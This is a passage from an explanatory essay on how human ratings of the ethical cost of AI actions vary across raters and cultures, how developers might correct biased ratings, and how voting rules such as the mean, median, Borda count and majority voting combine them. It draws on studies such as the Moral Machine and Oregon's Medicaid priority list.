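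The table leaves more than two thirds of the variance unexplained. Since nobody rated a prompt twice, the researchers can't say how much of the rest is noise. But some of it must be consistent within each rater, because a rater's own scores helped the language model GPT-4.1 predict her other scores. Given her scores for 100 prompts, the model predicted her scores for the other 50 with an average error of about 20 points, compared with about 25 when it was given the group's average scores instead. The improvement may have come from her moral views or from a habit of choosing high or low numbers.

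Disagreement was greatest for prompts written at levels 0.4 to 0.8. The scale may account for part of this. Because raters can't give scores above 100, the standard deviation can't exceed about 22 when the mean score is 95, but it can be as high as 50 when the mean is 50.

The percentages also depend on the choice of prompts. Borderline prompts vary less than a mix of harmless and monstrous ones, so a more varied set would probably have given the prompt features a larger share. All 100 raters were in the United States, and a group that small cannot represent even that country well.

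### Cultural differences in safety ratings

Few researchers have collected the data needed to compare cultures. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched for safety datasets that recorded both where raters came from and demographic details such as age and gender. Of 1,062 candidates, eight qualified. Raters in those eight had judged material such as social media posts, chatbot conversations and AI-generated images.

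The researchers grouped countries into cultural zones using the Inglehart–Welzel map, which is based on the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. For ratings on a scale, their starting model was

H_ij = β₀ + u_i + v_j + ε_ij,

where H_ij is rater i's score for item j and β₀ is the overall average. The term u_i is how far rater i tends to score above or below that average, v_j is how far item j does, and ε_ij is whatever remains. They then added the raters' age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and finally their cultural zone.

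Adding cultural zone to demographics improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets, usually modestly. It reduced the unexplained variance between raters by an average of 4.6 per cent across all eight, with reductions of 18.5 per cent in one dataset of images and about 1 per cent in one of chatbot conversations. People from the same zone therefore still differed a great deal from one another.

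Even a clear difference between zones may not be a moral one. If raters in one zone score everything ten points higher, they may have stricter standards, or they may just use the scale differently. The remainder, ε, is also ambiguous when each person rates an item only once, because it mixes noise with the rater's particular reaction to that item.

Saakyan and colleagues split the map into four quadrants and call an item culturally sensitive if most people from exactly one quadrant would consider it unsafe. They use each quadrant's ratings to calculate H, the probability that most people from that quadrant would call the item unsafe, assuming at the start that every level of agreement is equally likely. They then multiply one quadrant's H by 1 − H for each of the others, and flag the item if the product is above 0.5.

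One flagged item was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. None of the 8 raters from the secular, self-expressive quadrant considered it harmful, but all 5 from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant did. These votes give H values of about 0.002 and 0.984, so the product is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.98.

In four of the datasets, between 11 and 14 per cent of items were culturally sensitive, compared with 3 per cent in a smaller one. If a developer left out the one quadrant that objected, its AI would treat those items as safe. But a threshold of 0.5 can also flag items by chance. Suppose two groups of three raters judge an item, and every rater is equally likely to call it safe or unsafe. The formula would flag the item about 22 per cent of the time, even though the groups don't differ. Most items had more raters and few would divide people so evenly, but chance probably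 accounts for some of the flags. With a threshold of 0.7, the overall rate falls to about 3 per cent. Saakyan and colleagues call their results a rough estimate, and acknowledge that a quadrant can group very different countries together.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known international data on moral judgments come from the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars that can't avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players saw 13 accidents per session and chose which of two groups should die in each. The groups differed in species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing legally. The game also varied whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve to save them.

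For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often players spared one kind of character than another. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players spared the young 49 percentage points more often than the old. Like a mean score, this figure doesn't show whether all players lean the same way or some always save the young and others ignore age. The game drew on about 26 million possible dilemmas, so players almost never saw the same one twice, and researchers can't directly measure noise from their answers.

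Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by the strength of their preferences. The Western cluster includes North America and many European countries, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America and France. The preference for saving the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern. Players in the Southern cluster also cared more about saving women and less about saving humans over pets. The preference for saving people who were crossing legally was about equally strong in all three.

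Some of these patterns follow known differences between countries. Players in more individualistic countries more strongly favoured saving the larger group and the young. Those in poorer countries and countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers. But before forming the clusters, the researchers rescaled each preference by how much it varied between countries, so a preference on which countries nearly agreed counted as much as one on which they differed widely. The clusters therefore show which countries lean further in some direction, but don't show that they hold opposite views.

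The players chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues say policymakers should not treat the results as the final word on what societies want. They take some reassurance from finding that countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers more similar to its own, with a correlation of 0.49. That makes it unlikely that the differences are just noise, but it can't show that the players think like other people in their countries. The dilemmas were also unrealistic because it was always certain who would die.

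Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that the game never let players say that age or sex shouldn't matter. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose, 87.7 per cent preferred saving women to saving men. When another group could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 per cent chose that.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their reply to Bigman and Gray, point out that two of those three options used the word "kill" and the equality option did not. Bigman and Gray had tried a less flattering wording in a second study, and the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points for half of the questions. Equality was still the most popular answer to most of them.

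The reply also presents data from 585,531 players who set sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. They still strongly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For sex and fitness, the most common answer was equal treatment. Each slider started at a position estimated from the player's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answer, but the pattern was similar among players who moved the slider.

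The two methods agree fairly well on sex but not on age. About 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and the elderly equally, while most of the slider users favoured the young. A developer who compared two countries surveyed in different formats could easily mistake this for a cultural difference.

### Where cultures agree

People in different countries can agree about which act is worse while disagreeing about how bad each one is. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, asked 70,000 people about three versions of the trolley problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers two of these, diverting the trolley and pushing someone in front of it. In the third, the side track loops back towards the five workers, and the body of the one worker on it stops the trolley.

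People in every country found the simple diversion the most acceptable and pushing someone the least acceptable. *Universals and variations* attributes this shared ranking to basic features of human thinking rather than to culture. The share of people who accepted each sacrifice differed substantially between countries. Acceptance tended to be lower where people find it harder to form new relationships, perhaps because they can't risk alarming the friends they have. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

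This pattern would let a developer use one ranking of these three acts in all 42 countries, but it would not justify using one set of costs. If a limit forbids acts with a cost above 60, people in one country might score only the push above 60, while people in another score all three acts above it.

### Facts, wording and values

Two raters can have the same values and still give very different scores. Suppose an AI managing a farm wants to spray a pesticide near a school. Both raters would give spraying a cost of 90 if the pesticide harms children and 10 if it doesn't. One thinks the chance of harm is 75 per cent, so she gives 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70. The other thinks it is 12.5 per cent and gives 0.125 × 90 + 0.875 × 10 = 20. The whole 50-point gap comes from their different estimates of how likely the pesticide is to harm children.

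Averaging the two scores gives 45, but averaging is a poor way to settle a factual question. If toxicologists put the chance of harm at 5 per cent, both raters' values imply a score of 0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 10 = 14, lower than either of them gave. A developer can detect this kind of dispute by asking raters what they think will happen as well as how bad the act is. She can then ask them to score each possible outcome separately and have the AI weight those scores by the best available estimates of the outcomes' probabilities.

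Other disputes arise because raters are answering different questions. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, show that even "treat them equally" is ambiguous. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving and killing a man. Equal treatment could mean choosing at random, which gives each an even chance, or ignoring their sex and staying on course, which kills the woman. In their survey, which described the impartial option in several ways, people mostly preferred impartiality, and staying on course was more popular than a random choice.

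Raters may also differ about whose point of view to take. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes earlier studies in which nearly 2,000 people said a car should give equal weight to passengers and pedestrians, but would rather buy one that put its passengers first. If one rater scores as a citizen and another as a customer, a difference in their scores doesn't show that they disagree.

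To find misunderstandings, a developer can ask raters to describe the act in their own words and say what they took the question to mean. If their interpretations differ, she should rewrite the question and ask it again, because averaging answers to two different questions doesn't answer either one. She can also include acts that nearly everyone judges alike. A rater who scores these acts 15 points higher than other people do probably uses the scale differently, and the developer can adjust for that.

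When raters share the same facts, understand the act in the same way and use the scale alike, any remaining disagreement is a difference in values. In the email case, Group A gave silence 10 and Group C gave it 100. Suppose the developer tells both groups that the equipment has a one in a million chance of injuring anyone, and Group C lowers its score to 60. She then explains that staying silent doesn't mean hiding the messages from an investigator, and Group C lowers its score to 45. If Group A stays at 10, the gap has shrunk from 90 points to 35, and the remaining 35 may reflect how much each group cares about honesty and privacy.

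Raters may also score a case differently because they don't believe the facts they are given. Someone whose brother died in a factory may not accept a survey's statement that the risk is one in a million. Raters can also bring different assumptions to the same picture. Awad and colleagues suggest that people in countries with weaker institutions are more tolerant of jaywalkers because they are used to seeing people break rules without punishment. In a city where nobody waits for the lights, crossing on red may not show contempt for other people, so respondents there may be judging a different act.

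More information and clearer wording won't remove a real difference in values. A developer then has to decide whose values count for the people the AI will affect, and whether to merge them into one score or let the AI behave differently in different places.

### Whether disagreement shows that no answer is correct

Suppose a hospital's AI could tell a dying man his prognosis against his family's wishes. Raters in one country give this an ethical cost score of 10, raters in another give it 80, and they still disagree after carefully discussing the facts. Some people would conclude that neither group is right, because there is no correct answer beyond what each culture accepts.

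Disagreement alone doesn't show that a moral question has no correct answer. People once disagreed about whether the Earth moves, and that question had a correct answer. The conclusion requires a further premise, such as that informed and careful people would eventually agree if there were a correct answer. A moral realist can reject that premise, because self-interest, upbringing or the difficulty of the question could keep people from agreeing.

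Relativists reply that the dispute about the Earth ended in a way moral disputes often don't. Astronomers made observations that both sides had reason to accept, and could explain why the losing side had gone wrong. In the hospital case, both sides may already accept every relevant fact. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that people's moral codes seem to reflect the way they live. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, not the other way round. If upbringing fully explains why raters in one country give a score of 10 and raters in the other give 80, a moral fact adds nothing to the explanation. Mackie concluded that moral claims are false, rather than true relative to a culture, but relativists can use the same observation.

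This reply is stronger than a simple appeal to disagreement, because it concerns the best explanation of disputes that survive discussion. But philosophers have disagreed about relativism for centuries, so if lasting disagreement among careful people meant that there was no correct answer, there would be no correct answer about relativism either. A relativist can limit her argument to moral questions, but she then has to explain why they are different.

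Agreement among raters doesn't show that they are right either. People in 42 countries ranked the trolley cases in the same order, which could come from a sound moral instinct or from a bias that all humans share. But disagreement still matters to a developer who believes there is a correct answer. If one group gives an act 10 and an equally careful and informed group gives it 80, at least one group is badly wrong, and she can't tell which from the scores.

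## Correcting ratings that fail moral scrutiny

Raters can agree with one another, give the same answers a month later, and still seem to be wrong. Suppose the raters in the email case give reporting the employee a cost of 60 if he is a manager and 20 if he is a cleaner. If staying silent has a cost of 36, an AI that follows these scores will report the cleaner but not the manager. The developer must then either build that privilege for managers into the AI or overrule the raters.

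### Oregon's priority list

Officials in Oregon faced this problem in 1990. They wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to everyone below the federal poverty level. To pay for this, they wanted to rank treatments and fund them from the top down until the money ran out. *Priority setting in health care* reports eleven public hearings, 47 town meetings and a telephone survey before the first ranking. The state's Health Services Commission used the answers to score how bad different states of health are. The standard next step, according to Hadorn in *Oregon priority setting process*, is to divide each treatment's cost by its expected health benefit.

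The resulting list ranked dental caps for exposed tooth pulp about the same as surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, two conditions that can kill. Depending on where the money ran out, the state might have paid for the caps but not the surgery.

Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a tooth cap costs $40 and improves a patient's health by 0.08, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), for five years. That is worth 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 healthy years, at $100 per healthy year. An appendectomy costs $5,000 and saves 40 healthy years, at $125 each, so the cap ranks higher. For the price of one appendectomy, the state could cap 125 teeth and gain 50 healthy years instead of 40. The arithmetic is correct, so anyone who objects has to dispute either the figures or the assumption that enough small benefits can outweigh a life.

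Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, report that some experts blamed poor data, while Hadorn blamed the method because it ignores the priority people give to rescuing someone whose life is in danger. The ratings themselves may also have been distorted. In one survey that Baron and Ubel cite, people gave life with a nearly harmless cyst on the hand an average rating of 92, where 0 was as bad as death and 100 was perfect health. Taken literally, that rating implies that curing thirteen such cysts would do more good than saving a life. In the invented example, if raters had overstated the benefit of the dental cap twofold, the cap would really cost $200 per healthy year, and the appendectomy would come first.

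Baron and Ubel also tested whether the urge to correct such a list is itself a bias. In an online study, 70 people rated how much good each of 16 treatments did, taking its cost into account. Each person then saw the treatments ranked by their own ratings and could mark any as too high or too low. Most people changed something, and they tended to move up treatments that were expensive or highly beneficial. The tendency was weak, with average correlations of about 0.1. Baron and Ubel attribute it to people weighing cost and benefit when they supply a number, but looking mainly at the benefit when they read a list. In a second experiment, with 66 people, the urge to revise was smaller when participants first said whether a treatment did more or less than half as much good as preventing a death. Better questions may therefore prevent some of the results that people later want to correct.

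In Oregon, the commission stopped ranking procedures by cost-effectiveness alone and relied more on its own judgment. Its members were five physicians, four consumers, a public health nurse and a social services worker (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Their revised list of 709 procedures began with treatment for bacterial pneumonia and ended with treatment for babies born without brains. The federal government rejected the plan in August 1992, mainly because it would have discriminated against disabled people, according to HHS's *Medicaid* (1992). The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993 but required a further revision.

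Oregon changed the method again in 2008, as the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) explains. Commissioners sort treatments into nine categories, with weights from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for care that makes little difference. They add up several scores for a treatment's impact, then multiply the sum by the category weight, the treatment's effectiveness and the share of patients who need it. Treatment for schizophrenia gets

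75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1 = 3,600,

while treatment for a mild sprain gets

5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2 × 0.1 = 2.

The current method uses cost only to break ties. Appendectomies have a category weight of 40 and wart removal has a weight of 1, so another embarrassment like the dental caps is unlikely. Commissioners had to move fewer than 5 per cent of the lines by hand, compared with over 70 per cent under the previous method. But this doesn't show that they influenced the list less, because much of their judgment may now be in the weights.

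### Social status and the German rule

Moral Machine players preferred to save people of high social status over those of low status. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, rank this preference fifth of the game's nine, ahead of the preferences for saving women and physically fit people. In the Southern cluster of countries, it was nearly as strong as the preference for saving the young.

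An ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry took the opposite position in 2017. It prohibited any distinction by personal features, such as age, sex, and physical or mental constitution, in unavoidable accidents. A car that obeyed this rule could not favour an executive over a homeless man, or a child over a pensioner, although favouring the young was one of the strongest preferences in the game.

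Awad and colleagues suggested building on the three strongest preferences. That would leave out status only because the preference was weaker, which is the wrong reason. Savulescu and colleagues point out that the game didn't test whether players would rather save members of their own ethnic group. Even if it had, and the preference had been very strong, a car should not act on it.

### Screening and informed deliberation

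The least controversial correction is to screen out unreliable answers, regardless of their content. Savulescu and colleagues would exclude judgments that depend on a passing mood, the order of the questions or the wording. They would also check that participants understood the cases, had time to think and represented the population. They consider the Moral Machine data fairly robust on these points, since age, education, income, sex, politics and religion hardly affected the preferences. This kind of screening therefore would not remove the preference for saving high-status people, and removing it requires an objection to its content.

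Some judgments are stable because people share the same false belief. Savulescu and colleagues cite a study of emergencies in which participants always put non-disabled people ahead of disabled people, even when the disability was mild. They also cite evidence that most people, including doctors, are poor at predicting how they would feel if they became disabled, and that disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives. A developer could give raters this evidence, let them discuss it with disabled people, and ask them to score the case again to see whether they still favor non-disabled people.

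Deliberation works badly when the participants don't represent the people a decision affects. In *Combining Deliberation and Fair Representation in Community Health Decisions*, Nagel argues that design defects undercut participation in Oregon's meetings, though observers praised them as a model of public debate. Most attendees were health professionals, while the plan mainly affected the poor. Discussion can also make judgments more erratic, as it did with the awards of the mock juries described earlier. A developer who tries deliberation should have a comparison group score the cases twice without discussion, since some people change their answers anyway.

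### Choosing without knowing one's own position

Rawls proposed that people choose principles for a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in it, so that they cannot favour themselves. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested the idea in five online studies with 2,508 participants, mostly UK residents. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, and a larger harvest earned a larger bonus. The other three members were computer programs, though only participants in the fourth study knew this. Some fields had many trees and others few. An AI assistant could either help the worst-off members or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those in the best fields. The researchers randomly assigned participants to choose the assistant's principle before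 or after learning which field was theirs.

In the first four studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst off. Their odds of doing so (the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it) were 2.2 to 9.3 times those of people who knew their field. In the fifth study, the researchers labelled the principles "A" and "B" and showed only charts of their results, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The veil may therefore prompt people to think about fairness only when the description includes words such as "most disadvantaged". If so, whoever writes the description has some influence over the choice.

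The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. Some people who had chosen to help the worst off now had a good field and would earn more by switching. In the second study, 66 per cent of these people kept their principle if they had first chosen behind the veil, compared with 30 per cent if they had known their position. In both groups, most people who had chosen the largest total harvest and now had a poor field switched. This makes the choice to help the worst off look more like a considered judgment. But participants had only two principles to choose from, and little money was at stake.

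The veil is designed to remove self-interest, which is only one source of bad ratings. A poor player who would save the executive in the Moral Machine is not favouring himself, and the veil does not automatically rule out his preference. Suppose someone knows she is equally likely to be the executive or the homeless man. A rule that always saves the executive gives her the same 50 per cent chance of survival as a coin toss. She has no selfish reason to prefer the coin, and may have one to prefer the rule if executives live longer. She will reject the rule only if she also cares about fairness. The tree-harvesting studies suggest that many people do, since in the first one references to fairness predicted choices behind the veil far better than attitudes to risk did.

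The veil can also support distinctions that the German commission prohibited. In two online experiments (414 and 1,276 participants) on rationing ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic, people who imagined not knowing whether they were young or old became more willing to save younger patients. Older participants went from opposing this to favouring it.

### Asking which values people consider wiser

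Another approach is to have raters judge one another's values. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried this with 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three contentious requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. GPT-4, a language model, then interviewed them about what they would pay attention to in answering it, to produce a card describing a value they held. Someone who began with "Abortion is murder" might end up with a card about helping the girl find people with more life experience. The interviews produced a card for 97 per cent of participants.

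GPT-4 also wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for web search, in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that ranks highly. If people judge honesty with tact wiser than bluntness, and patient listening wiser than honesty with tact, both judgments raise the score of patient listening.

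The value "Informed Autonomy" was the most common among participants who had had or considered an abortion. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as evidence that the method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts beforehand. The result is promising but concerns only one value on one question. When the researchers showed participants where their own value had ended up, 89 per cent considered its position fair.

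The main weakness is that GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce the model's biases and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A developer could test this by showing half the participants the original story and the other half a story in which the change is reversed. If both groups approve of the change they read about, they are responding to the storytelling.

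The interview also changes what participants say. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes the method as filtering out ideological slogans to reveal the criteria underneath. But a participant who says "Abortion is murder" is also judging an act to be seriously wrong, and a card about consulting wiser people omits that judgment. This is a serious loss for ethical cost scores, because the omitted judgment is the rating. Participants who began with ideological statements felt as well represented as the others, which suggests that they did not mind but doesn't show that they had withdrawn the claim.

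### Testing ratings against moral theories

Savulescu and colleagues propose a fuller procedure, collective reflective equilibrium, which applies Rawls's method to a population's judgments instead of one person's. After the ratings are screened, a group that may include policymakers, ethicists, scientists and citizens checks whether each preference fits moral theories that philosophers take seriously. The group should work from the public's intuitions and set aside its own. A preference that fits several theories has a strong claim to influence policy, while one that conflicts with most reasonable theories should be dropped, however popular it is.

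Savulescu and colleagues illustrate this with three theories: utilitarianism, which aims to produce the most wellbeing; Kantianism, which rules out trading one person off against another; and contractualism, which favors what people would choose from behind the veil of ignorance.

| Preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Against | For | For | Keep |
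| Save women over men | Against | Against | Against | Drop |
| Save the young over the old | Against | For | For, if the gap is large | Perhaps keep for large gaps |
| Save non-disabled over disabled people | Against | Depends on wellbeing | Depends on severity | Needs more evidence |

The condition in the third row comes partly from an experiment in which participants had to choose which of two infants to save. They usually chose an infant who would live much longer than the other, but tended to toss a coin when the difference was small, such as 40 years against 41.

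The preference for high status would probably fail this test. A Kantian would reject it for the same reason they would reject the preference for women. A utilitarian might save a surgeon because she will save other patients, but that is a reason to value her skill, not her status, and it would apply equally to a badly paid nurse.

Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling a popular preference that some theories support and others reject. The result also depends on which theories the group includes. If two more theories that forbid trading lives were added, three theories would reject the preference for saving more people and two would support it. The procedure is now the basis of a research programme in Singapore, and Bauer (2026) lists AI among the areas it covers.

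### Whose morality does the correcting

Whoever applies these methods has moral views too. If a developer discards the ratings she considers prejudiced and keeps those she shares, the final scores reflect her own opinions but appear to have the public's authority. Both the German commission and Savulescu and colleagues reasoned carefully, yet a car programmed by the commission would ignore age, while one programmed by Savulescu and colleagues might save a child before a pensioner. Savulescu and colleagues themselves warn against replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

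A developer can rightly answer that leaving the ratings alone also imposes somebody's morality, in this case on the homeless man whom the players would sacrifice. But this doesn't show that the developer is the right person to correct them.

She can make her influence visible by publishing the filter, ideally before she sees any ratings. Oregon's published formula lets anyone recalculate the score for schizophrenia and object to the weight of 75. Publication helps most when someone can reject the result, as the federal government did in 1992. If a company announces that it has adjusted the ethical costs, its employees may have no way to challenge the adjustment.

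Reporting the scores before and after correction shows how much the developer changed them. If she changed 70 per cent of the scores, she can't honestly say that they came from the public. The comparison has to start from the raters' raw answers, because a developer who builds her own views into earlier steps will have little left to change at the end.

It would also reveal choices that a general rule leaves open. Suppose the developer in the email case decides that rank should not matter. Any single cost for reporting an employee would satisfy that rule, but she still has to choose one, and the raters gave her 60 for managers and 20 for cleaners. Silence has a cost of 36, so the AI will report everyone if she chooses 20 and nobody if she chooses 60 or the midpoint of 40.

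The developer can best answer the charge of imposition by justifying the correction on grounds the raters themselves accept. She can show them both scores, ask whether a person's rank should make a difference, and have those who say no choose a single number. The people who kept their principle after the veil lifted, and those who thought their value's place in the moral graph was fair, had accepted a result in roughly this way.

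Even so, someone has to decide which of a rater's conflicting judgments counts as her own standard. Baron and Ubel's participants gave one answer when they rated treatments and another when they saw the list, and either could be the mistake. Some raters will also see both scores and still insist that managers deserve more protection. The developer shares no standard with them that she could use to correct them. If she overrules them, she is relying on her own moral judgment and should say so when she publishes the scores.

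## Combining the ratings into one score

Suppose the developer in the email case finds no prejudice or misunderstanding left to correct in the ratings, but the three groups still disagree. Group A (45 per cent of raters) gives reporting a cost of 30, confronting 45 and silence 10. Group B (30 per cent) gives them 50, 45 and 20, and Group C (25 per cent) gives them 5, 45 and 100. The AI needs one cost for each option, and the developer can choose among several reasonable rules for combining the ratings.

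| Rule | Report him | Confront him | Stay silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 29.75 | 45 | 35.5 | Report |
| Median cost | 30 | 45 | 20 | Stay silent |
| Borda points from 100 raters | 95 | 55 | 150 | Stay silent |
| Pairwise majorities won | 1 | 0 | 2 | Stay silent |
| Cost from the most critical group | 50 | 45 | 100 | Confront |

### The moral assumption in each rule

The mean multiplies each group's score by its share of the raters and adds up the results:

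report: 0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 50 + 0.25 × 5 = 29.75

confront: 0.45 × 45 + 0.30 × 45 + 0.25 × 45 = 45

stay silent: 0.45 × 10 + 0.30 × 20 + 0.25 × 100 = 35.5

Averaging the ratings by group size assumes that a point of cost matters equally whoever gives it. Groups A and B prefer silence to reporting, but only by 20 and 30 points, while Group C prefers reporting by 95. The majority's preference comes to 0.45 × 20 + 0.30 × 30 = 18 points and the minority's to 0.25 × 95 = 23.75, so the average favors reporting. That is a good result if Group C has noticed a serious wrong that the others take lightly, but a bad one if its members simply tend to use larger numbers.

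The median is the middle rater's score when raters are ordered by score. For silence, 45 per cent gave 10 and the next 30 per cent gave 20, so the median is 20. For reporting, 25 per cent gave 5 and the next 45 per cent gave 30, so the median is 30. Using the median assumes that a score's distance from the middle doesn't matter. Group C could have given silence 21 instead of 100 without changing the result. This protects the AI from a few wild scores, but it also gives people who see a grave wrong no more influence than people who see a slight one.

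Under the Borda count, each rater gives an option one point for every other option she considers worse. Group A gives silence 2 points, reporting 1 and confronting 0. Group B gives silence 2, confronting 1 and reporting 0, while Group C gives reporting 2, confronting 1 and silence 0. With 100 raters, silence gets 45 × 2 + 30 × 2 = 150 points, reporting gets 45 × 1 + 25 × 2 = 95, and confronting gets 30 + 25 = 55. The rule counts every step in a ranking equally, so the step from confronting to reporting in Group B, which is 5 points in the original ratings, counts as much as Group C's 55-point step from confronting to silence.

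Pairwise majority voting compares two options at a time. Silence beats both of the others by 75 to 25, and reporting beats confronting by 70 to 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out a well-known defence of this rule, Kenneth May's 1952 proof that when there are only two options, majority rule is the only method that handles every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a change of vote break a tie. But a developer may not want to treat both options alike. Just as courts presume a defendant innocent, she might want more than a bare majority before an AI uses someone's private messages against him.

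The last rule judges each option by the highest cost any group gives it and selects the option for which that cost is lowest. The result is to confront the employee, which no group gives a cost above 45, although no group considers it the best option and Group A considers it the worst. Rawls argued for judging social arrangements by how they treat the worst off, but a high cost here means that a group disapproves, not that its members will suffer. The rule also ignores the size of each group. If the developer applied it to individuals, one eccentric rater could rule out confronting the employee by giving it a 100.

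The mean, the median and the most critical group's cost are all on the original scale, so an AI can weigh them against the value of its task. Borda points and majority wins only rank the options, so a developer who uses them needs another way to decide how much task value to give up to avoid the worse act.

### Comparing one person's numbers with another's

Averaging makes sense only if a 50 from one rater means about the same degree of wrongness as a 50 from another. If Group C gives 100 to anything it dislikes, the mean of 35.5 for silence overstates how wrong people think silence is.

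One remedy is to normalise each rater's answers by setting her lowest score to 0 and her highest to 100. Each score becomes

100 × (score − her lowest score) / (her highest score − her lowest score).

Group A's scores for reporting, confronting and silence become 57, 100 and 0. Group B's become 100, 83 and 0, and Group C's become 0, 42 and 100. The means are now about 56 for reporting, 81 for confronting and 25 for silence, so the AI would stay silent instead of reporting.

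Normalising gives a rater who keeps all her scores between 40 and 60 the same influence as one who uses the whole scale. It also erases real differences in how strongly people feel. Group B's 30-point gap between reporting and silence and Group C's 95-point gap both become 100. If Group B considers all three options fairly mild, normalising has turned a mild preference into an extreme one. Adjusting each rater's scale with acts that nearly everyone judges alike, as described earlier, avoids some of this. Her scores for those acts show whether she uses high numbers for everything or only for this case.

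The need for comparable numbers also determines how far Arrow's theorem applies. Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn several people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a complete and consistent group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone ranks X above Y, the group does too.
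- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- There is no dictator, whose preferences always prevail whatever the others think.

Pairwise majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose a third of raters rank three acts X, Y, Z from least to most wrong, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Two thirds consider X less wrong than Y, two thirds consider Y less wrong than Z, and two thirds consider Z less wrong than X, so the majority judgments form a cycle. The Borda count avoids such cycles but fails the independence condition.

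Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out averaging comparable scores, because averaging uses more information than rankings contain. If every rater gives X a lower cost than Y, X has a lower mean. The comparison depends only on the scores for X and Y, the means never rank options in a circle, and no single rater always decides the result. Arrow deliberately excluded such rules in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, where he states his result with the proviso "If we exclude the possibility of interpersonal comparisons of utility". He thought such comparisons had no meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen and others concluded instead that rankings contain too little information for good social choices.

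Sen also proved in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds when people give numbers, if nobody can compare one person's numbers with another's. Collecting numbers is therefore not enough to avoid the problem. In the email example, suppose the developer adds a fourth option, sending the messages to a newspaper, and everyone gives it a cost of 100. Group A's normalised cost for reporting falls from 57 to 22, and Group B's falls from 100 to 37.5, because both groups now have a much worse option at the top of their scales. The mean cost of reporting becomes 0.45 × 22.2 + 0.30 × 37.5, or about 21, while silence stays at 25. The AI would now report the employee, although nobody has changed their mind about reporting or silence and nobody wants the messages sent to a newspaper.

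Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even if people's numbers can be compared in both levels and differences, workable rules must ignore some questions about how benefits are distributed. Surveying a sample doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem either, because Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, proves similar impossibility results for rules that use only some people's rankings on some issues. But Qiu also shows that a large enough sample can stand in for the whole population. On yes-or-no issues, a majority vote in the sample comes close to the best available match with the population's views. For a limited number of issues with more than two outcomes, a rule can score each possible group decision against the sampled rankings and pick the one with the highest average. That decision will score nearly as well in the whole population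 as the best possible decision.

Ethical cost scores may be easier to compare between people than happiness, because two raters can look at the same anchor and discuss whether an act is worse, while neither can feel the other's pleasure. The comparison is still rough, so a developer who averages the scores should check whether modest changes to one group's scale would alter the AI's choice. In the email case, if Group C's true score for silence were 76 instead of 100, the mean for silence would fall to 29.5 and the AI would switch to staying silent.

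### The voting rule inside preference learning

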